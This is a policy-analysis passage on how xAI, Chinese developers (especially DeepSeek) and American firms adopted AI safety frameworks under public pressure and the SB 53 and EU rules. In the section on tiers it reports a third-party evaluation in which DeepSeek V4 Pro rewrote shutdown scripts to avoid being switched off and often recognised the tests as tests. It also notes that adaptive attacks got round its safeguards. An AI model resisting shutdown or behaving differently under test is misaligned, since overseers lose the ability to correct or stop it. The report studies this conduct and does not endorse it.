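The Information reported the violation in late September, when California's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The limit may have influenced how xAI trained or tested that model, or xAI may just have been lucky.

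### What the criticism achieved

The July criticism probably led xAI to publish the Grok 4 model card. xAI had not published a card for any earlier model, and this one appeared about five weeks after Fortune ran Nolan's article. The change lasted beyond Grok 4, and xAI published a card for its coding model almost immediately. That card included the score showing that xAI had broken its own rule, which outsiders would probably not have known otherwise.

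It is less clear that the criticism produced the framework. xAI had already committed to publishing a final version. At the end of July it also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which requires a framework, and this gave it another reason to finish one in August. The criticism may have led xAI to finish sooner.

There is little evidence that critics made xAI's safety framework more demanding. Barak and Marks wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, but the final version has fewer thresholds for those than the draft suggested. It is also more sceptical in tone and describes loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative", which is odd given that xAI's founder has warned about them for a decade.

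xAI's documentation has improved since then. On 31 December 2025, the day before the California law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a successor called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and xAI (2026) later revised it using terms from the European code. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a changelog that lists corrections to four sets of test results, whereas a year earlier the company had deleted the British institute's findings without a word. These improvements came after the July criticism, but they also came as legal requirements took effect, and the dates fit the legal explanation better.

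### Why xAI could ignore its critics

xAI started late, which is a reasonable excuse for a thin draft in February 2025. It had existed for less than two years, and Google DeepMind had been studying dangerous capabilities for longer than that. The excuse is much weaker by July, when xAI had caught up well enough to release one of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic was also a young company when it published the first framework.

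According to AI Lab Watch, xAI's small safety staff limits what the company can do. This could explain the weak tests and the missing research on loss of control, but not the silence about Grok 4. If Hendrycks was right that xAI had run its tests by July, publishing the results would have taken a few people a few days. xAI also chose the size of its safety team, and a company under more pressure could have hired more people.

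Musk's control of the company is a better explanation. Public criticism often works by helping someone inside a company, such as a worried director or a safety team that wants more time, win an argument. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. Nobody at xAI had comparable power over Musk. Bad press could embarrass him, but he had been getting a lot of it for years.

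Musk's control explains how he could disregard his critics, but not why someone so worried about AI would want to. He may do so partly because he favours a different solution. He has argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be good for humanity because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without. On that view, building a truth-seeking model is the safety plan, and thresholds are secondary. That might also explain why xAI chose an honesty test for loss of control. AI Lab Watch rejects the argument on the grounds that nobody knows how to make a model reliably curious and that a curious AI might seize power to learn more.

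Musk may also have put competition first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match their companies' commercial conduct. A founder's warnings are therefore weak evidence of what his company will do, at xAI or elsewhere.

Political alliances probably helped too. Musk was a major donor to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and worked in his administration until the end of May 2025, so he was still in government when xAI missed its deadline. They fell out publicly in June, so the alliance poorly explains the weak framework in August. Even so, on 14 July, six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

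xAI was therefore highly exposed to people who could do little to it. Journalists and rival researchers could damage its reputation, but they did not control its funding, its chips or its contracts. G42, which had far fewer critics in the West, depended on American officials for its chips and published a fuller framework.

Campaigners have since tried to reach people with more influence over xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI and prepared to sell shares to the public. In 2026, WIRED reported that several AI safety groups, including The Midas Project and Encode AI, had argued in a letter that xAI's poor safety record could affect how investors saw the combined company.

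## Chinese developers, from unkept promises to DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

xAI's critics worked for rival companies and spoke to the American press, so they could at least embarrass xAI. Chinese developers had few critics of that kind. No American senator could expect Zhipu's chief executive to turn up at a hearing, and Western campaigners rarely wrote to MiniMax about biological weapons. If Western public pressure makes companies adopt safety frameworks, Chinese companies should have adopted them late or not at all.

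Chinese developers adopted safety frameworks late. None of the twelve companies in METR's 2025 count is from China, and DeepSeek seems to have been the first Chinese company to publish a framework, on 3 December 2026. That was more than three years after Anthropic and 22 months after Meta. It is much harder to say how much of the delay comes from low exposure to public pressure, because Chinese developers also differ from American ones in their government, their business model and, for most of the period, the strength of their models.

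### Why China is an imperfect comparison group

The Chinese state regulates AI directly. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most generative AI services to the Chinese public. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to check for. Most of them concern what a model says, such as content that undermines state power or discriminates against a group. The standard also sets numerical thresholds. For example, a model has to refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should not answer. Chinese developers therefore had such thresholds when Google DeepMind and Meta had no framework, but the thresholds were mainly about forbidden speech.

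Regulation of this kind could discourage voluntary frameworks. A company that has already satisfied a regulator may think it has dealt with safety, and its safety staff will spend their time on the tests that can delay a launch.

Official testing bodies have also had different priorities. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, started a safety benchmark that included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Its May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A new state-led benchmark in July 2026 again addressed hallucination, along with data leaks (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators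 target large model risks*). That summer CAICT also invited companies to register their models for tests, offering certificates and published results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A developer that wanted to look responsible in China could get a certificate, which its customers probably valued more than a list of thresholds.

Open weights would also make Chinese developers slow to adopt safety frameworks, even if Western politicians had pressed them hard. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. As with Meta, a strict threshold could force such a company to stop releasing its weights.

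The last big difference is capability. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Chinese companies spent the next two years catching up, and by June 2026 the gap was much smaller. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. It also cites the former White House adviser David Sacks, who put the American lead at six to nine months.

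A lead of that size cannot explain a three-year delay. Anthropic published its policy when its best model was Claude 2, and DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was clearly more capable than that. DeepSeek went about two years without a framework after passing the level at which Anthropic had decided it needed one. Being at the frontier may matter more than reaching any fixed level, because Anthropic did not know what the next generation of models would be able to do, whereas a company six months behind can watch what happens when someone else releases one. That would excuse part of the delay, but probably not all of it.

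Chinese companies have also faced some pressure from abroad. DeepSeek became famous worldwide in January 2025, and foreign governments reacted quickly. According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it. A US government institute later tested DeepSeek's models and reported security weaknesses and censorship (MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*). But most of the concern was about where users' data went and what the model would say about Chinese politics, which gave governments no particular reason to ask DeepSeek for a policy on biological weapons.

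Western ideas about AI risk also reached China by other routes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that the subject became a legitimate policy concern in China, though secondary to economic growth, partly because prominent Chinese figures attended the 2023 Bletchley summit and signed a statement on extinction risk. So the summit that put pressure on Google and Meta may have put a little on Chinese companies too, through their own government. In that case, comparing the two groups would understate the effect of pressure.

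### Two sets of commitments

Chinese developers fall into three groups according to what they promised. Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which works under the guidance of government ministries. Other Chinese developers signed neither.

The domestic text covers some of the same ground as the Seoul text but asks for much less on severe risks.

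| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Domestic commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | AI safety and security in general, including data and infrastructure |
| Testing | Assess risks across a model's life | Test models before release, including with red teams (testers who play the attacker) |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | None |
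| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Organisation | Assign roles and resources | Set up a safety team or a structure for managing risk |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Information about safety measures and about what models can and cannot do |

A company could keep the domestic promises without writing a safety framework. It needed a team, some tests and some public information, and most of the signatories probably already had at least the team and the tests. The Seoul text, however, specifies a document and a date, so an outsider can tell whether a company has kept its promise.

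None of the three Chinese signatories met the Seoul deadline, and no later framework from any of them has come to light.

The three Chinese signatories were among the eight of twenty that still had no framework in December 2025. If being Chinese made no difference, the chance of all three being in that group would be only about 5%. This suggests that it did make a difference, but three companies is a very small sample, and the figure doesn't help to separate the effect of low exposure to public pressure from that of other things Chinese companies have in common.

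01.AI has a decent excuse, because early in 2025 it gave up training very large models and began building business products on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. In January 2025, less than four weeks before the deadline, the American government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu may have signed at Seoul partly to improve its reputation abroad, and a framework could do much less for that reputation after the blacklisting. MiniMax had no comparable setback.

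Zhipu and Meta both publish the weights of many of their models, and both signed at Seoul on the same day, committing to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Meta, which politicians watched constantly, published one a week before the summit, but Zhipu, which most Western politicians had never heard of, did not. The pressure explanation predicts this difference, and open weights cannot account for it. But Meta's models were still stronger and more widely used than Zhipu's in early 2025, so capability could also explain it. And Mistral, a European company with open weights and the same deadline, did not publish a framework either.

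The domestic commitments made no visible difference to adoption either. One of the seventeen signatories has published a framework, and it took almost two years to do so. The developers that signed neither text have no publicly known frameworks.

### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

A company can test its models carefully without publishing a framework, so the absence of frameworks could give too bleak a picture. The best figures on testing come from the American research firm SemiAnalysis. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report:

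- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model;
- nine, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch;
- 813 had no safety disclosure of any kind.

That leaves 13 releases with some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

These percentages understate how much the companies disclose about their most important models. Chinese developers often release a model in many sizes and variants, and a small translation model or a new size of an older chatbot hardly needs its own test for biological weapons. The percentages also include models from 2021, when no one published such tests. A fairer measure would count only each company's flagship models since 2024 and include American developers, several of which have also published late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4.

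Having only nine early results is harder to excuse, because these companies have released dozens of flagship models between them. Even if all nine results were for flagships, most flagships would have been released without an early result.

Chinese developers have probably run some of the missing tests. Digitimes, citing the South China Morning Post's unnamed sources, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, though its scope and date were unknown. Experts told reporters that the Chinese authorities were alert to threats from AI, and that companies kept quiet to avoid damaging confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore non-profit on AI governance, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to raise money. If this is right, publishing a list of dangers harms companies in China in a way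 that it does not in California, so a Chinese company could be as worried as an American one and still stay silent.

Companies have become more open in the past few months. In November 2026, Tencent had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

### Chinese models for a safety framework

After mid-2025, a Chinese company writing a framework could start from a Chinese one. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing, evaluating and reducing the risks, and deciding who is in charge. The framework sets two kinds of threshold for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale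 manipulation and loss of control. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, such as a model that makes a mass-casualty biological attack feasible, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting close to a red line.

This framework is a template for other developers, so it doesn't count as adoption by a company. The laboratory has used it, though. Its first report, in July 2025, found that none of the leading models it tested had crossed the red lines, but some had crossed yellow ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026. A second version of the framework followed.

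The other domestic source is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee writes under the guidance of the internet regulator. The first version came out in September 2024, the second a year later and the third in September 2026. The framework lists risks ranging from biased data and leaked secrets to weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control, and recommends measures for developers, service providers and users. It has no legal force, but Chinese companies have good reason to follow it because the same regulator decides which services can launch.

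By the autumn of 2025, these documents together had given Chinese developers a detailed method and a sign of official approval. No developer used them to write a company framework for another year. A lack of examples to copy may help explain why Zhipu missed the Paris deadline, but it cannot explain why companies published no frameworks in the first half of 2026.

### What DeepSeek published

According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each domain, evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards bring the resulting risk down to an acceptable level.

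The second question is less common in such policies. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives DeepSeek's example: a model that can deceive people poses a different problem from one that is also inclined to deceive them.

DeepSeek then places each unreleased model in one of three tiers, separately for each domain, so a model that lags behind its competitors overall could still be placed in the top tier for hacking.

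| Tier | The model's level in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without outside filters; possibly a release in stages; approval by the ethics committee |
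| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

The policy requires separate approval for releasing a model on DeepSeek's own servers and for releasing its weights for download. The filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with downloaded weights, so DeepSeek tests the model without those filters before publishing the weights, and could approve a model for its website but not for download.

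This is a sensible answer to the problem Meta faced. If DeepSeek builds a model too dangerous to give away, it can still sell access. The company repeats in the policy that it will continue to publish weights, arguing that they help research, let outsiders inspect its models and give defenders tools they can run themselves.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It may pause it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). All three remedies concern release, while the Seoul text, which DeepSeek never signed, also covered development.

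An AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy. It has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts if it sees a need. DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported. But the committee gives the final approval, and its members from the product and model teams will usually want the release to go ahead.

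DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. Among other things, each card will state that the company evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give the reasons for releasing it (程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). This may be the most useful part of the policy, because if DeepSeek keeps the promise, it will publish more safety results at launch in a year or two than all nine companies in the SemiAnalysis review had published by September 2026.

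ChinaTechNews repeats a description of DeepSeek's policy as China's first on frontier risk written specifically for open weights, without saying whose description it is. The description is probably true if only companies are counted. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a full risk management framework 17 months earlier, so DeepSeek's policy is not the first Chinese document of its kind. Meta had also applied a safety framework to open weights in February 2025.

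### The trouble with relative tiers

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so the capabilities each tier covers change over time. If the strongest downloadable model can guide a beginner through most of the steps in making a pathogen, a new DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at this would be L1, even though it might have been L3 two years earlier. DeepSeek could then publish the model's weights after a standard assessment, without a red-line analysis.

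A good argument for this is that someone who wants to make a pathogen can already download the stronger model, so the weaker one adds little danger. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, by contrast, stops the threshold from rising as everyone's models improve. DeepSeek's approach is closer to Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

The argument weakens when many companies rely on it. An L1 release cannot raise the level of the strongest open model, but every L2 release can, and the next company then compares its model with the new one. A series of small steps, each defensible by comparison with the last, could end with very dangerous models free to download. DeepSeek seems to have seen this problem, since its evaluators must record what a model adds to the total risk over time as well as what it adds compared with existing models. The red-line analysis is also supposed to provide a standard that stays the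 same whatever competitors release. But that analysis applies only from L2 upwards. ChinaTechNews also notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models.

Tests of DeepSeek's flagship model show how the tiers might work in practice. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the August 2026 version of V4 Pro and agreed not to review or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared that version with its April predecessor, two open-weight Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a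 complete attack on a live target by itself.

On those results, V4 Pro would probably be L1 in all four domains, and DeepSeek could publish it under the lightest rules. But some of Concordia AI's other findings were worrying. Without outside filters, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of shutdown tests, compared with 12% with them. Concordia AI warned that the model often seemed to recognise these tests as tests, so the 40% figure should be treated with caution. When attackers adapted their methods to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

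Concordia AI concluded that less dangerous capabilities do not always mean less risk in use. DeepSeek's tiers depend mainly on capability, so a model with weak safeguards can still fall into the lowest tier. DeepSeek also assesses tendencies and safeguards at L1, and could use that assessment to stop a release. The strictness of the assessment will matter a great deal, because most of DeepSeek's models have been weaker than the strongest competitors in at least some domains.

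### Why DeepSeek published in December 2026

DeepSeek attributes its policy to rising capabilities, citing big jumps in what models can do and growing research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). This is direct but weak evidence of a motive, because almost every company introduces its framework this way. It also does not explain the date. Capabilities had been rising for years, and nothing in Concordia AI's results suggests that DeepSeek's current model had just crossed a dangerous level. DeepSeek may be preparing a much stronger model, in which case it would want rules for L2 and L3 before it needed them.

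Concordia AI's influence on the policy's content is also well documented. The policy cites the red lines in the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and DeepSeek was paying Concordia AI to test its model in the months before it published the policy.

DeepSeek probably planned the tests and the policy together, rather than writing the policy in response to the test results. The results came out on 25 November, eight days before the policy, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have written a 12-page policy and set up a committee in that time. The shutdown problem was also already known. In late October, a Chinese safety group had reported that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)). If the tests and the policy were parts of one plan, DeepSeek's reason for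 making that plan is still an open question.

Chinese rules on research ethics probably explain DeepSeek's committee. Since December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members, a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has almost the same name and the same minimum size, but the national rules also require members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek invites outsiders only when necessary. The rules do not explain the policy as a whole well, because they had been in force for three years by December 2026 and do not require companies to publish thresholds.

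The word "systemic" in the title suggests European influence. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risks" for broad social effects such as job losses, whereas in European law the term means severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. DeepSeek likewise describes its subject as risks from "high-impact" dual-use capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for AI developers, names four risks that developers must always assess. DeepSeek's four are nearly the same, but leave out radiological and nuclear weapons.

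The law applies to foreign companies that offer such models in Europe, so DeepSeek had a practical reason to follow it. But the Chinese framework of 2025 drew its red lines in almost the same four areas, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knows the European rules well. The EU's AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators. DeepSeek could have picked up European language from Concordia AI without thinking about European regulators. No public statement by DeepSeek shows which explanation is right.

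American threats are the least convincing of the proposed causes. In April 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly considering penalties that would stop DeepSeek from buying American technology, and a congressional committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and of using restricted chips. A policy about cyberattacks and chemical weapons addresses none of those complaints. A company worried about sanctions would do better to publish something about its chips or its data. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek wrote the policy in response to American threats.

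If Sun is right that American companies publish risk assessments partly to reassure investors, DeepSeek may also have published its policy partly for that reason. In mid-November 2026 the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported on a DeepSeek fundraising of around 100 billion yuan with 31 investors. The only evidence for a link is that the fundraising and the policy came close together.

DeepSeek may also have noticed what its American competitors were doing. In the weeks before it published the policy, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. The Chinese articles by 刘 and 程 both discuss the policy alongside these announcements. The announcements came too late to have prompted the policy, but they may have encouraged DeepSeek to publish it that week.

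The Chinese government's attitude probably matters more than any of these, although the evidence is indirect. In 2025, companies reportedly kept their risk tests private because the authorities were nervous about the subject. In May 2026, China and the United States began an official dialogue on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered, and in September the state issued the third version of its safety framework. By then, a prominent company could publish a document about losing control of AI with less fear of embarrassing the authorities. Encouragement from officials would count as public pressure as long as it had no legal force, but a measure of exposure based only on Western hearings and headlines would miss it.

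## What changed when California and the European Union made frameworks a legal matter

No Chinese law required DeepSeek to publish its policy, and the twelve earlier adopters had no legal duty to publish theirs. By December 2026, however, the law required the largest American developers to do so. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

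The two laws allow a second test of why companies write frameworks, by comparing the same company before and after the legal duty, such as Meta in early 2025 and in mid-2026. If companies left out certain risks through years of hearings and open letters but covered them once the law applied, public pressure on those points was probably weak.

This test has confounders too. Models became much more capable over the same months, which could have led companies to revise their frameworks anyway. The laws also took effect for most of the leading developers at about the same time, so there are few similar companies not covered by the laws to compare them with.

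### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to write a framework for catastrophic risks, put it into practice and post it prominently on their websites, according to the bill summary published by the news organisation CalMatters. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* defines a large developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The legal text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

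California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). A company can break the law by publishing no framework, by making misleading statements or by failing to follow the framework it wrote. The last is the biggest change. When xAI exceeded its own limit on lying in August 2025, the main consequence was bad publicity, but a similar breach in 2026 could lead to a lawsuit.

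The fines are still small. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue limit, and it is trivial for Google. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

The European rules apply to providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act requires these companies to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Independent experts prepared the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

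California therefore relies mainly on disclosure to the public, while the EU relies mainly on disclosure to regulators, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. This matters for measuring adoption because a company could satisfy the AI Office with a document that outsiders never see in full.

The Commission had to wait a year to enforce the European rules. Its powers to demand information or recall models began on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for a large developer is far more than California can impose.

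### Who signed the European Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The safety chapter hardly applies to many of the 21, which are small European firms. The table covers the companies most relevant to this comparison.

| Company | European Code | Public safety framework in July 2025 |
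|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed in full | Yes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Draft |
| Meta | Refused to sign | Yes |
| G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | Not on the list | Yes |
| IBM, Mistral | Signed in full | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu | Not on the list | No |

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply. Similarly, xAI has to show separately that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

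The signatures do not match the companies' earlier behaviour very well. Meta refused the Code even though it had met the Seoul deadline with a framework, while xAI, which had missed its own deadline and ignored most of its critics, accepted the one chapter on severe risks. Companies may have decided mainly on legal and commercial grounds. For instance, the Code also covers copyright, which is unrelated to severe risks such as biological weapons but could cost a developer a great deal.

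Mistral signed the full Code but still has not published a framework. It may have given one to the AI Office or argued that its models fell outside the safety chapter.

### Legal documents beside voluntary ones

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI waited until the last day. As with the Paris summit, the deadline led companies to publish close together, but Anthropic again published before xAI.

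The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It also explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which describes what Anthropic considers best practice even where that differs from the law.

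Anthropic's voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers fewer risks than its compliance framework. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and the references to cyber operations, as GovAI noted. Two months earlier, the compliance framework had included all of them.

Having two documents probably also limits what the law can enforce. California can fine a company for breaking its legal framework, but a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is much harder to enforce. A cautious lawyer would put the promises the company is certain to keep in the legal document and the more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. Anthropic gives a more innocent reason for having two documents, which is to keep its voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers most important.

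When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Less than ten weeks later, Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment. The law did not prevent this, though Anthropic made the change openly and explained it at length.

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has the same name as Microsoft's policy. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it wrote for the European Code. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI published the new document on 28 May 2026, five months after the Californian duty began and two months before the Commission could enforce its rules, so the European date explains the timing better. Until then, OpenAI presumably relied on an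 earlier document to meet the Californian duty.

This document's treatment of manipulation is some of the best evidence that the law changed what a company wrote. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing, but OpenAI did not restore the category. Thirteen months later, "harmful manipulation" was one of four risks in OpenAI's legal document. The European Code requires signatories to assess it, which is by far the most likely reason for its return.

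However, OpenAI did not set any tiers or threshold for manipulation. The document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and describes what a model in each tier can do. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The law led OpenAI to include manipulation in the document but let the company decide how much to say about it.

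Other companies also filled gaps in their frameworks. Meta's first framework covered only misuse, but by mid-2026 the company had added provisions on loss of control and more detailed descriptions of threats. Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, reviewers credited these additions but still found too few numerical thresholds and no truly independent audits. They also objected that xAI's thresholds were effectively not binding because the company had not specified who makes decisions.

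Five of the nine companies in the index published fuller frameworks. All five belong to American groups and are the kind of company that SB 53 targets. The other four, Mistral and three Chinese developers, had published none by June 2026. This fits the idea that the Californian law made a difference. But the five already had frameworks, which are easier to extend than to write from scratch, and they might have revised them without any law. Meta had also changed its leadership, and reviewers noticed afterwards that it took frontier risks more seriously.

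SB 53 is a poor explanation for why companies adopted frameworks, since the leading American developers had all published theirs before Newsom signed it. Legislators made an existing practice a legal duty, and some of the companies helped them. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law and later said that the ideas behind its own policy had informed both SB 53 and the European Code. OpenAI is a better test of the law's effect because it had opposed the bill.

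### The retreat from pause commitments

While the legal documents covered more risks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their voluntary commitments to pause. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also gone back on its pause commitments. Anthropic's retreat is the easiest to follow because the company publishes old versions of its framework and explains its changes.

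| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready during training | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | No general promise to pause |
| Competitors | Strict safeguards by default, which Anthropic might lower if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones | More modest safeguards by default, which Anthropic will strengthen in certain cases |
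| Protection against theft by states | Required for a model that dramatically speeds up AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | An overall risk report every three to six months |

The new version still allows for delays, but ties them to what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies have similarly capable models and one of them lacks strong safety measures, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations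 if other companies don't.

The old promise also had an exception, set out in a footnote, that applied if competitors were careless. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Many readers took the pause commitment to be binding, but GovAI's researchers thought Anthropic probably would not have paused in practice. They disliked the change at first but became more positive about it, partly because the new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

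Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy:

- Its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and better models were available by the time they finished.
- The political climate had become "anti-regulatory", and the federal government was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
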